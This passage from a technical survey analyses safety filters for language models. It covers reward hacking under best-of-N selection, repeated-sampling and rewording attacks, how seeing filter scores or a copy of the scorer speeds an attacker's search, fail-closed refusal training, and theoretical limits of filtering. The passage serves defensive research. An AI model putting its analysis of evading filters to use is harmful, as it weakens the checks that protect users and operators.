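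In the experiment with Beaver, cPes kept the unsafe share closer to that of a random choice than best-of-N did. With Skywork it did worse than best-of-N, with 8.7% unsafe selections against 6.8%. cPes relied less on the reward model's ranking, which limited the effect of Beaver's mistakes but also reduced the benefit from Skywork, which tended to rank safe answers higher. cPes therefore protects against a bad reward model, but reduces both safety and helpfulness when the reward model is good.

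Reducing $\kappa$ itself requires a better filter or a stricter threshold. Another option is to rank the passing answers by a weighted mix of helpfulness and a second safety score, preferably from a model whose mistakes differ from the filter's. The penalty rule above could set the weight. Wachi and colleagues didn't test this combination, although it would address the cases where a safe answer was available but an unsafe one ranked higher.

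### Reward hacking without a filter

The same kind of failure can happen without a safety filter. Khalaf and colleagues use the term "inference-time reward hacking" for the pattern described earlier, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Safety hacking involves a second imperfect model, the filter, whose mistakes determine which unsafe answers the ranking can select.

Their proof that quality changes direction at most once also allows quality to fall first and then rise. A method that looks harmful with few candidates could therefore be useful with more.

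Khalaf and colleagues study two ways to select less aggressively. Soft best-of-N picks answer $i$, with score $r_i$, with probability proportional to $e^{kr_i}$. For the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 and $k = 1$, the probabilities are 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. A larger $k$ brings the method closer to ordinary best-of-N. Best-of-Poisson, which the paper introduces, always sends the top answer but varies the number of candidates at random around a chosen average. Best-of-Poisson needs only one setting and comes very close to the ideal generator from reinforcement learning, with a difference in KL divergence of at most 0.007 nats if the scores follow a uniform distribution.

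HedgeTune finds the best setting by comparing the scores with measurements of true quality on a sample of answers. For soft best-of-N, the ideal $k$ is where score and true quality stop being correlated among the selected answers. Sharper selection helps below that point because higher-scoring answers are still better on average, while beyond it the higher scores mostly reflect scoring errors.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the reward model misjudge only the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N. In a more realistic test, they trained very small reward models to imitate a larger one, in some runs with a quarter of the training labels wrong. With some of these models, true quality rose and then fell, and tuning prevented the fall. When a reward model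 was misleading from the start, the best setting was no selection.

HedgeTune is hard to apply to rare harms because it requires knowing the true quality of the sample answers. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger model as the judge, but its mistakes then become part of the measurement. Human labels would avoid this problem, but telling a 1% rate of unsafe answers from a 2% rate takes roughly 2,300 labelled answers at each setting, by a standard sample-size calculation. A designer would also have to repeat the labelling after changing the generator or the reward model.

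### Is best-of-N still a reasonable choice?

Huang and colleagues argued in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N is not the best choice in theory. In Sriraman and Block's summary of that work, best-of-N can fall short of the highest possible average quality when the reward model is accurate on average, and a more cautious method, which penalises selection for moving away from the generator's usual answers, does better. cPes applies the same type of penalty after filtering. But Sriraman and Block also note that well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the cautious method in practice, either giving better quality or needing fewer samples.

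Sriraman and Block's defence of best-of-N measures success by how often judges prefer the selected answer. They measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two ordinary answers in the wrong order. If this error is $\varepsilon$, the loss from reward hacking grows roughly in proportion to $N\varepsilon$, because selection can make a misjudged answer up to $N$ times as likely. Too small an $N$ also causes a loss, because good answers may never appear among the candidates. Sriraman and Block prove that when $N$ is chosen to best balance these two losses, best-of-N performs close to the best that any method could with the same information.

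They also offer a simple method that requires less careful tuning of $N$. The server draws many candidates and sends one at random from the top $1/M$. With 500 candidates and $M = 20$, it picks from the top 25. Drawing more candidates makes the cut-off more precise without making selection more extreme. Sriraman and Block show that, by their measure, the method of Huang and colleagues can do worse than this one by an arbitrarily large factor.

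Each of these methods limits how much more likely an answer is to be selected than it would be in a random choice from the same set. The next table gives each method's limit, assuming that the filter has already removed the answers that fail. The last column applies the limit to a case in which 1% of the passing answers are unsafe and outscore every safe one.

| Method | Maximum increase in an answer's probability | Unsafe answers sent, at most |
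|---|---|---|
| Random choice, or resampling | 1 time | 1% |
| cPes with $D/\beta = 3$ | 4 times | 4% |
| Soft best-of-N with $k = 1$ and scores from 0 to 3 | 20 times | 20% |
| Random choice from the top twentieth | about 20 times | about 20% |
| Best-of-20 | 20 times | 18% |
| Best-of-500 | 500 times | 99% |

Choosing from the top twentieth is therefore about as risky as best-of-20 in this case, but its risk stays the same if someone later raises the number of candidates to 500. A designer who wants to hold the rate of unsafe answers to 4% has to accept much weaker selection for helpfulness, or improve the filter until fewer than 1% of the passing answers are unsafe.

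Sriraman and Block's result doesn't settle which method is safest, because rare catastrophic answers hardly affect their measure. One such answer in 100 lowers how often judges prefer a system's answers by at most one percentage point, and a small gain in helpfulness on the other 99 could offset that loss. Tuning $N$ for preference alone could therefore make it too high for safety. A designer who combines a filter with best-of-N should measure the share of unsafe answers separately, with the same number of candidates the server will use and a judge that wasn't used in the selection.

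## Can an adversary search against the same filter?

Attackers can select among answers too, by sending the same request repeatedly and keeping any harmful answer that gets through. If each try succeeds with probability $q$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Suppose a generator answers a request harmfully once in 1,000 tries. Without a filter, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer. A filter that misses 10% of harmful answers lowers the chance per try from 0.001 to 0.0001, so the attacker needs 10,000 tries for the same 63% chance. Few people would type that many requests by hand, but a program that sends one per second would finish in under three hours.

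Rare failures also add up without any attacker. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each one harmfully. Such a model gives one harmful answer a day on average and, by the formula, at least one on 63% of days.

This is the easy case for a defender because $q$ stays fixed. The filter's 10% miss rate is an average over many harmful answers, but attackers can reword the request until the generator complies more often or the filter misses more of the generator's answers. If rewording raised the miss rate to 90%, the attacker would need only about 1,100 tries, almost as few as with no filter.

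### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues measured how often generators give harmful answers when someone repeats a query. They tested five open models with safety training on 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. Each model first gave one answer per query, choosing the most likely token at every step. It then generated 10,000 answers per query at temperature 1.0. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

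| Generator | Queries with a harmful answer: one try | Queries with a harmful answer: 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling exposed 6 to 60 times as many queries. None of these generators had a filter, so the results measure the harm probability $p$, not the chance of getting past a scorer. A short test also rules out little. A generator that refuses a prompt 20 times in a row, as many did in Larsen's experiment, could still answer it harmfully up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence.

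The judge's mistakes may inflate these numbers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of queries would appear to have a harmful answer even if the generator never wrote one. The actual error rate is probably much lower, because only 17.9% of queries appeared to have a harmful answer from Olmo. If the judge errs equally often on every query, its error rate is at most about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, mistakes would explain less than a quarter of the result for Llama 3.1 8B, unless the judge errs more often on Llama's answers.

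Drawing 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper way to estimate small probabilities. They altered each generator to produce harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the original generator writes answer $y$, $\tilde\pi(y)$ the probability for the altered one, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

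$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\tilde\pi(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Suppose half of the altered generator's answers are harmful and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.5 divided by 5,000, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling. It requires the generator's weights, so if a company keeps them private, only the company can use it to look for rare failures.

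The researchers then had another language model paraphrase 309 of the queries, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Some paraphrases changed the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. For one query, Phi-4's harm probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful paraphrase. By the formula, an adversary would need about 1.1 million tries with the original to have a 63% chance of success, but only about five with the paraphrase. This is an extreme case, but it shows that rewording a query can improve an adversary's chances far more than repeating it.

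The repeated-attempt formula also applies when an attacker rewords a query. If a share $F$ of wordings have a harm probability below some level, the chance that at least one of $n$ random wordings exceeds it is $1-F^n$. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of their paraphrases and used it to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The prediction assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones, but a determined attacker will look for queries that don't.

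### What the attacker can see

The more each failed attempt reveals, the faster an attacker can find a wording that gets past the filter. Some attackers have a copy of the classifier, some see its scores, and others see only whether the server blocked the answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99% of wordings succeed once in 10,000 tries, the other 1% succeed once in 20, and a wording's score is enough to show whether it is weak.

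| What the attacker has | How the attacker searches | Average tries on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks only | Repeats one ordinary wording | 10,000 |
| Blocks only | Uses a new wording every time | About 1,700 |
| Scores | Tries new wordings until one scores well, then repeats it | About 120 |
| A copy of the scorer | Finds a weak wording offline, then repeats it | About 20 |

Scores help an attacker because they show whether a failed attempt came closer to passing than the one before. If 99% of attempts are blocked, learning whether an attempt passed gives the attacker 0.08 bits of information on average. A score with two decimal places gives up to 6.7 bits.

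An attacker with a copy of the scorer can search without the operator seeing or limiting the attempts. The last row assumes that the scorer checks prompts or that the attacker can generate similar answers independently, because a copy of a scorer that checks answers is less useful without a comparable generator. Anyone can download guard models such as Llama Guard, so if an operator uses one unchanged, attackers can get the same scorer. The linear probe in Anthropic's latest published design is harder to copy because it reads activations that outsiders can't compute without Claude's weights.

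Tests on generators suggest that access to a model's internals helps attackers more against some models than others. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) compares attacks that use a model's internal calculations with attacks that use only its answers. Against Llama 2 7B, the best attack with internal access succeeded on 58% of harmful prompts and the best without it on 11%. Against Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 81% and 82%. These systems had no output filter, so the comparison doesn't show how much seeing a filter's scores would help an attacker.

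### A generator that resists 7,200 tries

Coalson and Hong's defence is a form of refusal training, so it lowers the harm probability $p$ but does not change the filter's miss rate. They found that refusal in several models depends heavily on a single direction in the activations, and that jailbreaks tend to weaken that direction. They call such models "fail-open" because one partial failure is enough to make them comply. A fail-closed model would keep refusing after losing one of its refusal mechanisms.

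Their training method finds the direction that the model currently relies on to refuse, then removes it from the model's calculations while training the model to refuse harmful prompts without it. The next round finds a new direction and removes both. The researchers ran ten rounds and kept the version that resisted attacks best on a separate set of prompts. Throughout, they trained the model to answer harmless prompts much as before.

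One of their tests used an attack that tries random variations of each harmful prompt until one succeeds. The next table gives the share of prompts on which the attack had succeeded after 1,200 and 7,200 tries.

| Generator and training | 1,200 tries | 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 91.4% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B, four other defences | 9.6% to 40.7% | 20% to 58% |
| Llama 2 7B, fail-closed | 8.4% | 14% |
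| Gemma 2 2B, original | 73.9% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 2B, four other defences | 1.3% to 32.9% | 8% to 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B, fail-closed | 7.5% | 12% |

The fail-closed version did best on Llama, but two of the other defences did slightly better on Gemma. All the results at 7,200 tries are multiples of 2%, which suggests a test set of about 50 prompts. If so, the gap between 8% and 12% is only two prompts.

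The attack success rate against the fail-closed Llama rose from 8.4% after 1,200 tries to only 14% after 7,200. If every prompt were equally hard, it would have reached 41%, so a few prompts must be much weaker than the rest. Limiting an attacker to 1,200 tries instead of 7,200 would reduce successes against the fail-closed version by 40%, but it would barely protect the original Llama.

A filter would help further. If it missed 10% of harmful answers and its misses were independent, 7,200 filtered tries would be equivalent to about 720 unfiltered ones, so the attack would succeed on fewer than 8.4% of prompts. An attacker who also searched for wordings that fool the filter would do better.

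The method worked on Granite 4.1 8B, a 2026 model from IBM, as well as on the older Llama 2 and Gemma 2. Across a set of other attacks, some of which adapted to each trained model, the average success rate fell from 46.0% to 1.9%. A rival defence reached 0.7%, but its version of the model answered only about 65% of harmless prompts, compared with 99.8% for the fail-closed version.

The method's clearest weakness is prefilling, which succeeded against the fail-closed Llama 3 8B more than 80% of the time, so that model would still need an output filter.

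### Why no filter can be perfect

According to several theoretical results, better training can't remove every weakness, but most of these results assume filters or attackers that differ from real ones.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that has to block programs according to what they do. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. For example, a program might run a long calculation and do harm only if the calculation finishes. A perfect filter would have to determine, for every calculation, whether it ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but malware detection shows that judging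 programs is hard in practice too.

The next result covers answers of limited length. It assumes that a coded version of a harmful text is also harmful if the user can decode it, that the generator can write in any code the user describes, and that the filter receives only the answer, not the code. For any innocent text and any harmful text of limited length, some code turns the harmful one into the innocent one. Any text could therefore be a harmful one in code, so the filter has to allow everything or nothing.

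This argument does not apply to a filter that also reads the user's messages, as Glukhov and colleagues note, because those messages may contain the instructions for encoding the answer. Anthropic's exchange classifier is one such filter. Real generators also make mistakes when they disguise their answers, as the accuracy losses in Anthropic's tests showed.

A user can also combine harmless answers into a harmful whole, but has to know how the parts fit together, which limits the danger. For example, someone who assembles a forbidden text from single letters has learned nothing new. In the worst case that Glukhov and colleagues describe, a filter that permits only two different answers could still leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 separate conversations, which an operator has a good chance of noticing.

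*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) measures how much more confident an attacker becomes in a forbidden conclusion over $k$ interactions, and proposes adding randomness to the answers to keep that gain below a chosen bound. The guarantee covers only $k$ interactions, so it means little if an attacker can open unlimited new accounts.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a filter can be both reliable and fast. They prove that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that opening it takes a long calculation. One such calculation is

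$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but cryptographers believe that everyone else needs $t$ squarings, one after another. The model has time to finish the calculation and recover a hidden instruction, but the faster filter doesn't.

The model in this proof is built to look for such puzzles, and Ball and colleagues accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They extend the result to any filter with a realistic running time, but only for models that cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key. They defend these constructions by noting that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once looked artificial, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts.

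Their result on answers is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the generator. It assumes that the world reveals harm and that neither model can detect it efficiently. This assumption may fit a complex business plan with unforeseen consequences. It fits weapon instructions less well, because an attacker has to understand the instructions to use them, and Ball and colleagues say that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise.

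They conclude that no filter outside the model can guarantee safety. Their proofs don't cover a filter that reads the generator's activations, such as Anthropic's probe. The result on fast filters also doesn't rule out a scorer as powerful as the generator, although running one would cost much more.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that can write any finite text, a program can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if an algorithm can always determine whether a text is forbidden. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that do harm when run is not. For an undecidable policy, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes.

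Infinitely many mistakes may still be rare in practice. A real server limits the length of answers, so a complete list of verdicts could exist in principle, but it would be too long to write down. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about $10^{2500}$ answers of 500 tokens. Amer and colleagues show that a filter can work well on average without the whole list. For any mix of traffic, some finite set of answers covers all but a tiny share of what the generator writes. A filter that passes only the permitted answers in that set lets no harm through and rarely blocks a good answer.

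The catch is that a low average error offers little protection against someone who chooses the requests. Let $\alpha$ be the share of uses that are attacks, $\sigma$ the chance that an attack succeeds, and $\lambda$ the least damage from a success. The expected loss per use is then at least

$$\alpha\sigma\lambda$$

If one use in 10,000 is an attack, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success causes at least $1 million in damage, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, however well the filter handles ordinary traffic.

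Amer and colleagues also note that perfect enforcement is possible when an AI agent can act only through commands that a monitor sees and can stop, since the monitor can block every command on a forbidden list. This can prevent the agent from deleting a file, for example, but not a person from carrying out its instructions elsewhere. For policies on the meaning or effect of text, they recommend that regulators and companies state a tolerated error rate for a given kind of use and adversary, instead of requiring that a system never produce certain text.

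### Making the search more expensive

Since no filter is perfect, defenders try to make the wordings that get past it harder to find and exploit. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring, as in other areas of computer security, but they don't measure how well these work.

Hiding the scores barely affects ordinary users, who only need to know that the server blocked an answer. In the invented example, it raises an adversary's average number of tries from 120 to about 1,700. The benefit on a real service would depend on how rare weak wordings are and how much the scores help an adversary find them.

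Limiting the number of tries per account works well when an attacker repeats a prompt that rarely succeeds, but badly when the attacker has found a prompt that often succeeds. If each account gets 50 tries, a prompt that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once per account. For a prompt that succeeds once in 20 tries, the chance is 92%.

Counting blocks is more effective than counting tries, because a block is better evidence of an attack. If the filter misses a share $m$ of harmful answers and the operator closes an account after $B$ blocks, the account gets a harmful answer with probability of at most

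$$1-(1-m)^B$$

The attacker's chance of getting a harmful answer through doesn't depend on how often the generator produces one, because each harmful answer either passes the filter or counts towards the block limit. With a miss rate of 10%, that chance is 10% if the account closes after one block, 27% after three, and 65% after ten. If a clever wording raises the miss rate to 60%, the chance with a three-block limit is 94%.

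False alarms make very strict limits impractical. Suppose they affect 0.05% of requests, which was the total refusal rate of Anthropic's final CBRN system. If they fall at random, 39% of innocent users who send 1,000 requests would lose their accounts if the operator closed accounts after one block, and 1.4% would if it closed them after three. Chemists and biologists would lose theirs far more often. The operator could review flagged accounts before closing them, but an attacker could keep searching in the meantime.

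An attacker can also open more accounts. With a limit of three blocks per account and a miss rate of 10%, an attacker needs just under four accounts on average to get one harmful answer, so the protection depends on how hard accounts are to obtain. Anthropic's charge for some refused biology requests has a similar purpose.

A second, different scorer can catch some of the harmful answers that an attacker gets past the first. Suppose a wording makes one scorer miss 90% of harmful answers while the other misses only 10%. If the server picks one scorer at random for each request, half of the harmful answers pass. If it requires both to approve, only 9% pass, provided their misses are independent. Random switching makes feedback harder to interpret, but an attacker can average out the noise by trying repeatedly.

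Coalson and Hong's experiments support the idea that backups need to be independent. They trained one version of Llama 3 8B as described above and another in which each round removed only the newest direction. Both versions learned several directions that could trigger refusal. When the researchers removed all ten directions, the first version still refused nearly every harmful prompt, while the second complied with 97% of them because its directions depended on one another. These experiments studied directions inside a generator, but two scorers trained on the same data could fail together in much the same way.

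Retraining on discovered failures can make a filter much harder to beat, at least with known attacks. On Gemma 2 2B, seven rounds of fail-closed training cut the average success rate of four strong attacks from 54.8% to 1.2%. Removing only the newest direction each time left a final rate about five times as high. A team that retrains a filter should probably keep old failures in the training data along with new ones. The gains may be smaller against people who keep adapting, since Redwood's adversarial training slowed its contractors but didn't stop them.

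How much retraining helps also depends on speed. An attacker can keep using a wording the filter misses until the operator notices it and deploys a fix, and a universal jailbreak could extract many harmful answers in that time. The operator must still test the retrained filter before deploying it, because it has new error rates and may block more innocent users than the old one did.
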